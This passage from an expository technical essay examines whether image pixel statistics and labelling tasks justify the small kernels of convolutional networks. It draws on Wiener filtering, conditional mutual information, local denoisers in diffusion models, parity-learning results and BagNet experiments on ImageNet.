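If $Q_{ij}=0$, no term contains both pixels $i$ and $j$, and they are independent given all the others. So $Q$ shows which pixels are directly linked, while the covariance matrix also includes the effects of long chains of links.

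When the statistics are the same everywhere, the waves that make up a Gaussian image are independent, and the exponent becomes a sum over waves of $-\tfrac12|\phi_k|^2/S(k)$. Suppose the power spectrum is exactly $S(k)=A/k^2$, where $A$ is the contrast constant of the spectrum, not the patch, and $k$ is in radians per pixel. The exponent is then

$$-\frac{1}{2A}\sum_k k^2\,|\phi_k|^2\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{2A}\sum_{\text{adjacent }i,j}(\phi_i-\phi_j)^2$$

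because multiplying each wave by its frequency amounts to taking the slope of the image, and on a grid the slope is the difference between adjacent pixels. (The two sums agree for waves much longer than a pixel. The average brightness needs separate treatment, since the formula gives it infinite power.)

In the version on the right, only adjacent pixels have direct links. The best guess for a pixel is the average of its four neighbours. The error variance of this guess is $A/4$, which is half the average squared difference between two adjacent pixels. The rest of the image cannot improve the guess. But the correlation between pixels falls only with the logarithm of the distance between them, even more slowly than in the woodland photographs. Similarly, each point on a rubber sheet pulls only on the points next to it, yet distant parts of the sheet rise and fall together.

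The spectra of natural images have exponents slightly below 2. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, put the exponent between about 1.7 and 1.9, and Ruderman and Bialek's woodland value was 1.81. With such an exponent, the direct links between pixels extend to every distance, because $k^{1.81}$, unlike $k^2$, does not correspond to any finite combination of differences between nearby pixels. In two dimensions, the strength of these links falls roughly as $d^{-3.81}$. Doubling the distance divides the direct link by about 14 but lowers the power-law part of the correlation by only 12%. The conditional mutual information of such a field also follows a power law, so strictly speaking the field has no finite Markov length, although in practice distant pixels have little direct influence.

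### Noise makes distant pixels useful

So far the neighbours' values were exact. Suppose instead that every pixel carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the task is to recover the clean image. A linear denoiser that treats every position alike multiplies each wave by some factor $w(k)$. The expected squared error for that wave is

$$(1-w)^2\,S(k)+w^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking the wave, and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

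$$w(k)=\frac{S(k)}{S(k)+\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2k^2/A}$$

for the $A/k^2$ spectrum. This is the Wiener filter. It keeps the slow waves, in which the signal is much stronger than the noise, and suppresses the fast ones.

The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off roughly as $e^{-d/\ell}$, where $\ell=\sigma/\sqrt{A}$. The best linear denoiser therefore has a length scale set by the noise, even though the correlations have none. Doubling the noise doubles the filter's width, and without noise the filter shrinks to a single pixel. For a spectrum with exponent $\alpha$, Hunt and colleagues give the width as $(\sigma^2/A)^{1/\alpha}$. With the woodland exponent, doubling the noise widens the filter by a factor of about 2.15.

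Noise also removes the independence that held in the row of pixels. If the noise has variance 1, equal to the signal's, estimating a pixel's clean value from its own noisy value gives a mean squared error of 0.50. Adding its two noisy neighbours lowers the error to 0.27, and using the whole row lowers it to 0.16. More distant pixels now help because averaging over more pixels further reduces the noise.

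The conditional mutual information between a noisy pixel and the rest of the row, given its two noisy neighbours, is 0.11 bits in this case. It falls to 0.004 bits when the noise variance is 0.01, because the neighbours are nearly exact, and to 0.001 bits when the variance is 100, because hardly any signal remains. Distant pixels therefore add the most at intermediate noise, and how much they add depends on how noisy the nearby pixels are as well as on the collection of images.

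### What changes when images are not Gaussian

Because photographs are not Gaussian, a distant pixel whose entry in $Q$ is zero may still improve a nonlinear prediction, even though it cannot improve the best linear one.

In one study, pairs of pixels appeared to account for most of the dependence at short range. In *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, Petrov and Zhaoping (2003) split the mutual information among nearby pixels into a part due to pairs and a part due to triples, using a large collection of natural images at several scales. Pairwise correlations produced a redundancy of 50%, meaning that half of the information in the pixels repeats what others already give. Three-pixel correlations added only 4%.

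This makes the Gaussian examples more relevant, since all the dependence in a Gaussian is between pairs. But the result does not rule out dependence that appears only in larger groups, and a few bits can still matter a lot, as the triples did in Batterman and Woodward's experiment with digits. Most of the information in a photograph is about exact shades of brightness, which help little in recognising what it shows.

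Denoising networks go beyond the Gaussian model by adapting to the image, whereas the Wiener filter takes the same weighted average everywhere. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) examines the weights that trained networks effectively apply at each pixel, and finds that the networks average over uniform regions and avoid blurring across edges. The useful neighbourhood of a pixel on a blank wall therefore differs from that of a pixel beside a door frame, although a convolutional layer has the same window in both places.

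Small windows have more difficulty when two distant regions share something that the region between them does not show. In a portrait, the colour of one eye is a good guide to the colour of the other, but the bridge of the nose is no guide to either. If the missing patch A is one whole eye, the other eye indicates its colour but the surrounding skin does not. If A is a single pixel inside the iris, the adjacent pixels already give the colour. How much distant pixels add therefore also depends on the size of the missing patch, and the claim that they add little is safer for single pixels than for parts of objects. The eye colours are related because both eyes belong to the same person, and the content of other pictures can link distant regions in the same way.

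### Testing local denoisers

Diffusion models offer a way to test these ideas. Such a model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, using a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones. If the network can do this as well from a small window of pixels as from the whole image, the pixels outside the window add nothing important.

The connection to conditional mutual information comes from a formula that Miyasawa published in 1961. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Scale Local Conditional Probability Models of Images*, use it in the form

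$$\hat{x}(y)=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla_y\log p(y)$$

where $y$ is the noisy image, $p(y)$ is the probability density of noisy images, and $\hat{x}$ is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. The gradient is called the score. If the conditional mutual information of the noisy images is zero, their density factorises as

$$p(A,B,C)=p(A,B)\;p(C\mid B)$$

If we take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to a pixel in the patch A, the last factor drops out because it doesn't contain A. The score therefore depends only on the patch and its ring, and so does the best denoiser for that patch, linear or not.

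Hu and colleagues prove a version for conditional mutual information that is small but not zero. If the Markov length is finite at every noise level, local denoisers can turn noise back into data with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$, provided the ring is about

$$r\gtrsim\xi\,\ln(NK/\varepsilon)$$

pixels wide, where $N$ is the number of steps and $K$ the number of pixels. For a given Markov length, the window thus grows only with the logarithm of the size of the image.

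They then tested this on MNIST's 28×28-pixel handwritten digits. They mixed each image with Gaussian noise in proportions $1-t$ and $t$, so that $t=0$ is a clean digit and $t=1$ is pure noise, and used neural networks to estimate how much information the rest of the image adds about the central pixel once the ring is known. This added information was small for clean digits, because the pixels around the centre almost determine the central pixel, and zero for pure noise. At $t$ of about 0.3 to 0.4, it rose sharply and remained high even for wide rings.

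Correlation could not have revealed this peak, because adding independent noise to two pixels can only reduce the mutual information between them. Every pairwise measure of this kind therefore falls steadily as $t$ increases.

Denoisers restricted to small windows failed at about the same noise level. With 7×7-pixel windows throughout, the model produced no recognisable digits. Hu and colleagues then used a whole-image network for $t$ between 0.2 and 0.5 and the small windows at all other times, and the results were as good as with the whole-image network throughout. When they swapped the two networks, many of the digits were unrecognisable. They found a similar pattern of conditional mutual information and small-window failures on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

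The comparison of generated digits relies on looking at sets of 64 samples. A seven-pixel window spans a quarter of the width of an MNIST image, and the band of noise levels that needs the whole image is not very narrow, at nearly a third of the range. Still, the swap is a strong test, because both mixed models use the same two kinds of network and differ only in when they use each one.

Hu and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase transition, like the one between a liquid and a gas. This interpretation calls for some caution, because the noisy row of pixels also has a peak at intermediate noise even though it contains no objects. Better evidence that the band is related to content comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*. They studied two large diffusion transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion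 3 Medium, which generate pictures from a class name or a text prompt. They measured how much the denoising step changed when they removed the class or prompt and, separately, when they let each part of the image attend only to nearby parts.

The two changes were largest at nearly the same noise levels. Distant context therefore seems to matter most while the model is determining the overall content of the picture. After that, it can fill in details such as fur or grass from the immediate surroundings. The experiment does not measure the Markov length directly, because Zhang and colleagues restricted existing models instead of training local ones, and information could still travel beyond the window by passing through several layers.

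### Does the locality come from the data or the network?

Trained denoisers in diffusion models may be local only because their designers gave them small windows. The usual argument for small kernels would instead attribute this locality to the images themselves, since nearby pixels carry most of the useful information.

A denoiser that fits its training set perfectly can only reproduce training images, but real diffusion models generate new ones. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute this to two restrictions in convolutional networks: locality, from the limited receptive field, and equivariance, from weight sharing, which makes the output shift along with the input.

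They derived the best denoiser that obeys these restrictions. At each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch in the training images, and moves the pixel's value towards the centre pixels of the best-matching patches. The result is a mosaic of pieces from different training images. The denoiser needs no training, but its patch size at each noise level is chosen to match a trained network. Starting from the same noise, it predicted the images that convolutional networks generated. The median $r^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best match on each of four datasets.

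The best-fitting patch size shrank as the noise fell, as the Wiener filter would suggest, and ended below about five pixels. This explains why both the theory and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of defect in generated images. With such a small window, the calculation for one part of a picture does not depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere.

However, a limited receptive field cannot explain all of this. Kamb and Ganguli tested two kinds of network, a ResNet and a U-Net. The ResNet has a receptive field of at most 17×17 pixels in images of 32×32. The U-Net shrinks and re-enlarges the image internally, and its receptive field can cover the whole picture, but at low noise it hardly used distant pixels.

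Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the locality of diffusion models comes from the images. They measured how strongly a denoised pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of varied 32×32 photographs, a U-Net without attention and a diffusion transformer both responded to a similar compact spot of input pixels, which shrank as the noise fell, even though the transformer has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The Wiener filter, which they computed from the covariance of the images without training a network, gave much the same spot.

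For this comparison they needed a form of the filter that does not assume the same statistics everywhere. It replaces waves with the principal components of the data, the patterns along which the images vary most:

$$W=U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}\right)U^{\mathsf T}$$

The columns of $U$ are the components and $\lambda_i^2$ are their variances. The components are close to waves for varied photographs, and the filter is local. Centred faces have components that are not close to waves, and the trained network's patterns changed with the components. A pixel near one eye responded to pixels near the other eye, and the pattern depended on the pixel's position in the face.

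In one experiment, researchers added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net on these images. The average image stayed the same, but all pixels on the letter now shared a random tint. At low noise, the network trained on the original images had responded only to a small spot, while the new one responded to a W-shaped region. A convolutional network can thus learn long-range links when the data contain long-range correlations.

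Lukoianov and colleagues then built a denoiser that replaces Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions taken from the Wiener filter. They compared how well several methods predict the output of a trained U-Net, and the table gives $r^2$ for each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Centred faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
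| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net, trained separately | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's method scores far below what they reported, but the two tests used different networks, so the figures do not settle which theory is better in general. The more important result is in the last row, where a second network with the same architecture and data predicts the first much better than any of the formulas do. The gap is largest on MNIST, where the covariance predicts the network's behavior poorly. Hunt and colleagues also cite MNIST as a case where dependence extends further than the correlations imply.

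The architecture still mattered in the W experiment, since the ResNet could not have learned any link longer than its receptive field allowed. Within that limit, the data seem to determine how much of that range the network uses. Lukoianov and colleagues take a similar view in the revised summary of their paper, where they say that architecture influences image quality but that its main role is to capture patterns of locality already in the data.

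Later work by Hunt and colleagues, who include both Kamb and Ganguli, partly supports the other side of this dispute. They found that local patch models also predict U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers early in training, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.85 to 0.93. The agreement peaked after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. Networks with no built-in locality therefore behave as if they had it for part of training.

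The same paper gives a reason to prefer a small window even when distant pixels do carry information. A patch model has to guess which training image its noisy patch came from. If the patch contains more information than it takes to single out one of the training images, the guess becomes certain and the model copies that image. The threshold is

$$I(\text{patch};\text{image})=\ln|\mathcal{D}|$$

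where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of training images and information is in natural units instead of bits. In one example, a patch 7 pixels wide denoised best. A patch of 5 pixels gave a poor result on both old and new images, while one of 15 restored a training image perfectly but failed on a new one. The best window thus depends on the amount of data as well as on the Markov length.

Pixel statistics support small windows most strongly in denoising, because the desired output is itself a set of pixel values. The Wiener filter follows from the covariance alone. The support is weaker for classification, because a classifier outputs a label and none of the formulas in this section include labels.

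### A coarse copy carries the long-range part

In the experiments with digits, small windows fail at the noise levels where the overall layout takes shape, but a network that reads the whole image at full resolution loses the efficiency of small windows. One solution is to shrink the image first. As Felzenszwalb and Oberlin (2014) note in *Multiscale Fields of Patterns*, local properties of a coarsened image reflect non-local properties of the original. After halving the width and height three times, two pixels that were 16 apart are 2 apart, so a 3×3 window covers both.

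Kadkhodaie and colleagues made this precise with the Haar wavelet transform, which takes each 2×2 block of pixels $a,b,c,d$ and computes

$$\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b+c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a+b-c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b-c+d)$$

The first number is proportional to the block's average and goes into a copy of the image at half the resolution. The other three record the horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences that the average leaves out. Together the four numbers determine the original pixels exactly. Applying the same step to the smaller copy, and repeating it $J$ times, splits the probability of an image $x$ into factors:

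$$p(x)=p(x_J)\prod_{j=1}^{J}p(\bar{x}_j\mid x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the copy after $j$ halvings and $\bar{x}_j$ are the details needed to recover the next finer copy from it. The equation holds for any image distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also assume that, given the coarser copy, each detail depends only on a small neighbourhood of that copy and of the other details.

One test of how much distant pixels add used centred photographs of faces, which have plenty of long-range structure. For 160×160 images, one network denoised a reduced 40×40 copy, using the whole copy at once, and networks with small windows restored the details. Shrinking those windows to 9×9 barely changed the results, even though a window that size covers only about one per cent of the positions at the finest scale. With 5×5 windows, the results were worse only at low noise levels.

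Ordinary denoisers working directly on the pixels got considerably worse as their windows shrank, especially when the noise was heavy. In heavy noise, even the multi-scale version with 5×5 windows did significantly better than an ordinary one with a 43×43 window. The multi-scale network's input covered the whole face, but in progressively less detail further from the pixel it was restoring.

The difference was also clear when the models generated 320×320-pixel faces. The network limited to a 40×40 window on the full-size image produced a texture of fragments resembling parts of faces, while the multi-scale model produced whole faces using 13×13 windows for all the details. *Mixtures of conditional Gaussian scale mixtures applied to multiscale image representations* (2011) had already reported a similar advantage. Its multi-scale model reproduced how filter outputs at distant positions depend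 on each other, but the single-scale counterpart did not.

These results support the narrower claim that details depend mostly on their surroundings once the coarse layout is known. A full-resolution pixel may still depend on distant ones when only the ring of pixels around it is known. Halving the resolution in a convolutional classifier similarly lets later kernels cover large regions of the image, though a classifier works from fine to coarse and keeps learned features instead of averages.

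The saving also has limits. A 9×9 window over the coarse copy and its three sets of details still contains 324 values, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider too many to explain how a network can learn from a realistic number of images. Their coarse network processes all 1,600 input pixels at once, and centred faces have an unusually regular layout. They expect that the coarse network would have to be much larger for more varied pictures.

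## Whether the label can be read from local evidence

Correlation and conditional mutual information describe images without reference to their labels. Small kernels suit a classifier only if small regions of an image hold most of the evidence for its label. Whether they do depends on the labelling task, which can change while the images stay the same.

### Two thought experiments

The two-corner rule, applied earlier to random black and white pixels, can also label ordinary photographs. A pixel counts as bright if its value is above the median for its position, and dark otherwise. The label is "same" if the top left and bottom right pixels are both bright or both dark, and "different" if not. All the measurements of photographs in the last two sections still apply, because only the labels are new.

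Yet small windows are almost useless for this task. Let $p$ be the probability that both corners are bright. Since each corner is bright half of the time, the probability that both are dark is also $p$, and therefore

$$P(\text{same}\mid\text{top left bright})=P(\text{same}\mid\text{top left dark})=2p$$

As with the random pixels, one corner alone leaves the odds where they were, although its exact brightness may shift them slightly.

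Suppose each image consists of 224×224 pixels of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and half of the images also contain a randomly placed 3×3 square whose nine pixels are raised by 2. The label is whether the image contains such a square. Neighbouring pixels have a correlation of only about 0.0002, all of it due to the squares. Single pixels are poor evidence, because noise alone pushes about 1,100 pixels above 2 in each image. But the sum over the 3×3 window that covers the square is on average six standard deviations above its mean under noise alone. Noise produces a sum that high somewhere in only about one in 20,000 images.

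The best possible classifier for this task computes how much more probable the image is with a square than without one. If $s$ is the pattern added to the noise, $x_p$ is the window at position $p$, and $P$ is the number of windows, this ratio is

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\exp\!\big(s\cdot x_p-\tfrac12|s|^2\big)$$

That is a convolution with one 3×3 kernel, followed by a nonlinear function and an average over all positions. A tiny convolutional network is therefore well suited to pictures whose pixels are almost uncorrelated. The small window is enough because the square is small, and weight sharing helps because it can be anywhere.

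Pixel correlation is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for small kernels to help. They are a poor choice for comparing the corners of the photographs, even though the pixels there are highly correlated, and the best choice for finding the square in the noise, which has almost no correlation.

Mori and Ueda (2022), in *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions*, call a target local if it depends on only a few input values, wherever they are. The corner label depends on two pixels, so it is local by this definition. One of their tasks is much like it. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is the sign of the product of two of them. Deeper networks made fewer errors on this task than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. When the target instead added up such products over all positions, deeper networks did worse.

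These networks were fully connected, so the order of the inputs made no difference. If the two numbers in each product are neighbours, a convolutional network can compute the "global" sum with kernels two entries wide, but no small window can compute the "local" product of two distant entries. Mori and Ueda's result therefore concerns how many inputs a target uses, not how close together they are.

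### Redundant and synergistic evidence

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, distinguish two ways in which separate regions of an image can provide evidence about its label. The evidence is redundant when each region indicates the same label on its own, as a cat's head and tail do for "cat". It is synergistic when the label can only be read from the regions together, as with a count of objects or a parity (whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even).

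To define this, they use the patch A, the ring B around it and the rest of the image C from the previous section, and add the label $S$. Evidence is redundant if knowing the label reduces what the distant pixels add about the patch,

$$I(A;C\mid B,S)\le I(A;C\mid B)$$

and synergistic if knowing the label increases it. The difference between the two sides has a direct meaning for a classifier:

$$I(A;C\mid B)-I(A;C\mid B,S)=I(S;A\mid B)+I(S;C\mid B)-I(S;A,C\mid B)$$

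The right-hand side is the sum of the information that A and C each give about the label, minus the information they give together. It is positive if their evidence overlaps and negative if together they give more information than that sum.

Suppose half of the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and we ignore the ring. A guess from the head alone is right 90% of the time, as is a guess from the tail alone, and their errors are independent. Each part gives 0.53 bits about the label, and together they give 0.74 bits, which is 0.32 less than the sum. This difference equals the mutual information between head and tail, which drops to zero once the animal is known. The opposite happens with the earlier pair of coin-toss pixels, where the label is "same colour". Neither pixel alone gives any information about the label, but the two together give one bit.

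Liu and colleagues assume that natural images are mostly of the redundant kind. Their common-cause hypothesis is that, for some constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (but not 0) and at every level of added noise,

$$I(A;C\mid B,S)\le(1-\alpha)\,I(A;C\mid B)$$

The hypothesis is that the label explains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the dependence between the patch and the distant pixels. For example, stripes at one end of an animal help predict stripes at the other end because the animal is a zebra. The hypothesis is trivially true if the label describes the entire picture, so it is only interesting for coarse labels. The label "face" does not explain why the two eyes in a portrait match in colour, so $\alpha$ may be well below 1 for class names.

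If the hypothesis holds, it links the locality of the label to the locality of the pixels. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$\alpha\,I(A;C\mid B)\;\le\;I(S;A\mid B)-I(S;A\mid B,C)\;\le\;H(S\mid B)$$

where $H(S\mid B)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the ring. If the ring already settles what the picture shows, the right-hand side is zero, and the distant pixels can add nothing about the patch. This is the reverse of the usual argument for small kernels, which starts from the pixels and concludes something about the label. The inequality also gives an explanation for the finding that diffusion models need distant context at about the noise levels where they settle the content of the picture. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the hypothesis, this need can arise only after noise has begun to hide the label locally and before it has hidden it in the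 whole image.

Liu and colleagues tested the hypothesis indirectly in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the image generator from the earlier attention experiment. They measured how much its predictions changed when each part of the image could attend only to a 15×15 neighbourhood, with and without a text description of the scene. Across 64 scenes, a description of about five words reduced the change by 20.7%, and one of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24.4%. The direction of this effect fits the hypothesis, but about three quarters of the change remained even with the longer descriptions. They note that restricting attention in an existing model does not measure the mutual information directly.

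In their other experiment, they tested how the evidence for a class depends on region size. They took one photograph from each of 100 ImageNet classes and used a classifier to pick the 64×64 crop that best showed the class out of 25 candidates. They also used the full 256×256 image and a 128×128 crop with the same centre as the smaller crop. After enlarging the crops to full size, they added noise, used a diffusion model to remove it, and compared a classifier's outputs before and after.

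With little noise, the classifier measured a close similarity between the restored picture and the original, even for the smallest crop. As the noise increased, the similarity dropped sharply towards zero, first for the 64×64 crop, then for the 128×128 crop and last for the full image. This order would be expected if many regions carry overlapping evidence, because a larger picture then has more partial evidence to combine. But the test favours small regions because it used the most informative crops, and it compares each crop with its own restored version instead of checking the true label. The diffusion model was also trained on whole photographs, not enlarged crops.

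### Edges, parts and objects

Redundant evidence can simply be added up. Other labels require combining pieces in a particular arrangement, and a convolutional network does this in stages. In the usual description of object recognition, edges form textures, textures form parts, and parts form objects. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Local Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, express this idea with functions such as

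$$g(x_1,\dots,x_8)=h_3\big(h_{21}(h_{11}(x_1,x_2),h_{12}(x_3,x_4)),\;h_{22}(h_{13}(x_5,x_6),h_{14}(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

The function depends on all eight inputs, but each step combines only two values. This hierarchical composition limits how a label can be built up from local evidence. Each $h$ may be complicated, but it takes only a few numbers from the level below as input.

Such functions take far fewer units to approximate with a network of the same shape. For $n$ inputs and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a network with a single hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n}$ units to approximate a general function, whereas a deep network that matches the tree needs on the order of $(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2}$. With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100 million units against 700. Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that every shallow network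 has to be that large, but Deza and colleagues argue separately that some functions of this kind do require a shallow network of that size.

In this theorem, the exponential saving comes from locality at each level, and weight sharing only reduces the number of parameters further. Sharing saved more than locality when we counted the weights of a single layer. Locality saves more here because the theorem concerns how many units a network needs to represent a function, and a function of two inputs is far easier to represent than a function of eight.

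The tree also has to group the right inputs. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (2016) shows that a deep network of moderate size can model very strong dependence between some sets of patches but not others, and that the order in which it merges patches determines which sets these are. Merging neighbours first assumes that the parts of an object lie next to each other.

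### Why training needs clues in small patches

Hierarchical composition does not guarantee that the label can be read from local evidence. The parity of eight bits, for example, fits the tree above. Each $h$ outputs whether its two inputs differ, and the last one outputs the parity, so a small local network can express it. But the evidence is as synergistic as it can be, because if the bits are fair coin tosses, even seven of the eight give no information about the label.

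In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer on 128-bit inputs, where the label was the parity of five of the bits. The network learned this rule perfectly when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6, but failed completely when every bit was a fair coin toss.

Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of the five is their product. With the biased coin, each bit has an average of 0.2, and the product of $m$ of the relevant bits agrees with the label to the extent of

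$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1\cdots x_m)\,y\big]=0.2^{\,5-m}$$

This is only 0.0016 for a single bit but rises to 0.2 for four bits, so every partial answer is a weak clue to the full one. With fair coins, the value is zero for every $m$ below five, so partial answers give no clue to the full one.

They explain the role of these clues with a network shaped like the tree, trained one layer at a time. Suppose a unit has to learn "or", which is true for three of the four patterns of two bits. If "true" goes with a positive label more often than "false" does, the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) moves the unit's response to those three patterns one way and its response to the fourth the other way, so the unit learns to distinguish the fourth from the rest. If the unit's correct output is uncorrelated with the label, the gradient moves all four responses towards the same value,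 and the later layers lose the distinction they need.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call the condition for success local correlation, which means that every step that affects the answer must, on its own, predict the label slightly better than a constant guess. They prove that their method then learns the rule from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of bits, at least when the bits are independent. Without the condition, no method based on slightly noisy gradients can learn all rules of this kind efficiently, whatever the network's design.

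This correlation is between a local pattern and the label, and is separate from any correlation between neighbouring pixels. In the parity experiment, the bits are independent in both versions. The biased coin makes the task learnable because partial answers become informative about the label.

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), which has similar negative results for parities, offers the intuition that photographs meet the condition because combinations of local features explain image labels well. In a small experiment, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network on a single randomly placed 3×3 patch from each ImageNet picture. The correct label was among its top five guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

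Nine pixels from an unknown place thus carry some information about the class, perhaps mostly through their colour. This faint evidence may be enough to start with, since the gradient needs only a slight preference. However, the experiment tests only the lowest level, and the condition must also hold for the edges, textures and parts in between. In *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, Mossel (2018) constructs hierarchical data for which this assumption would not be safe. Statistics that relate only a few features at a time to the labels are useless there, while an efficient algorithm that uses all the data, including unlabelled examples, recovers the labels. He does not consider his models suitable for images.

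### The same pictures with different tasks

Deza and colleagues tested how much the advantage of convolutional networks depends on the task. They compared a deep convolutional network with a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of object, and a set of scenes reduced to the same size. In one condition they scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, in both training and testing. The last row of the table gives squared errors, so lower is better there.

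| Task | Convolutional, intact | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 86.2% | 57.4% | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| Recognising scenes | 61.9% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Estimating the average colour | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Scrambling removed the convolutional network's entire lead in recognising objects and scenes, and left it slightly behind. It made little difference to the fully connected network, as expected. Scrambling scatters the pixels of every edge and every eye across the picture, so it destroys the local evidence for the label as well as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The object and scene results are often taken as evidence that convolutional networks exploit that correlation, but they cannot show which of the two losses removed the lead.

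On the colour task, which uses ordinary photographs with their correlations intact, the convolutional network still had nearly eight times the error of the fully connected one. Scrambling did not significantly change either network's error. Correlations between neighbouring pixels therefore gave small kernels no advantage when the task was to average all the pixels. This agrees with Mori and Ueda, who found that a single hidden layer was best for linear targets.

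One weakness is that the networks in the table differ in depth, training and number of parameters as well as in locality. The revised version of the paper, *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), adds two fully connected networks, one wide and one deep, with as many parameters as the convolutional one. The convolutional network still recognised intact objects best, but all three did about equally well once the pixels were fully scrambled. Another convolutional network, with only about 6,000 parameters, roughly matched the much larger fully connected networks on intact objects, so the convolutional advantage evidently did not come from size.

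In the revised colour experiment, scrambling lowered the main convolutional network's error, bringing it closer to that of the fully connected network. This may be because a small window in an ordinary photograph often shows a single surface, while a window of the same size in a scrambled photograph holds a random sample of colours from the whole picture. If so, the correlation between neighbouring pixels was a handicap, because they repeated the same information instead of adding to the estimate.

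The revised paper also includes a texture task, in which the networks had to name the object from an image that kept only its texture. The convolutional networks did slightly better than the others, but scrambling hardly affected any of them. This is puzzling if texture consists of local patterns, because scrambling destroys those. The images kept some of the original photographs' colour statistics, which may have been enough for much of the task.

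An average is an easy case because it does not depend on pixel positions. A sharper test would use a label like the corner comparison, which depends on particular distant pixels, for the photographs. Neither version of the paper includes such a test. The experiments still support Deza and colleagues' main conclusion that whether a problem is hierarchically local depends on both the pictures and the task.

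### Classifying photographs by adding up patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well ImageNet labels can be predicted from local evidence, using a network that cannot relate distant parts of a picture. They started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced most of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which combine channels without using neighbouring positions. This limits the receptive field of the last convolutional layer to 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels, depending on how many 3×3 kernels remain.

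The network, called a BagNet, turns each patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 features $\varphi(x_p)$. It then computes the evidence for class $c$ as

$$z_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} w_c\cdot\varphi(x_p)$$

where $P$ is the number of patches and $w_c$ is a set of learned weights for the class. The features may be complicated functions of the patch, but beyond it the network can only take an average. Moving the patches around would not change the answer. The name comes from "bag of words" methods for text, which count the words in a document and ignore their order.

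With patches of 17×17 pixels, each about 0.6% of a 224×224 image, the correct label was among the top five guesses for 80.5% of the images. Brendel and Bethge describe this as AlexNet's level of performance, although the version of AlexNet that won the 2012 competition reached 84.7%. With patches of 33×33 pixels, about 2% of the image, top-five accuracy was 87.6%. Earlier bag-of-features methods, which used hand-designed features, had reached at most about 75%.

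For this benchmark, then, most of the evidence is local and redundant enough that it can be summed across patches. The exact strength of each patch's evidence mattered surprisingly little. When Brendel and Bethge reduced it to a yes-or-no vote for each class, the accuracy of the 33-pixel version fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points at the best thresholds.

To check whether ordinary networks use the same strategy as BagNets, Brendel and Bethge covered patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up evidence, the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16, the sixteen-layer network of Simonyan and Zisserman, when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The sum matched the combined effect less closely in deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that they relate distant parts of the picture.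 Covering the patches that mattered most to a BagNet also sharply reduced the confidence of all the ordinary networks tested, so the networks rely on many of the same regions.

BagNets compute the evidence from each patch explicitly, so one can look up which patches decided the answer. They recognise flamingos largely by their beaks and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. They often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold a tench up as a trophy when they photograph it. This cue works well on ImageNet but would not help identify a fish in a river.

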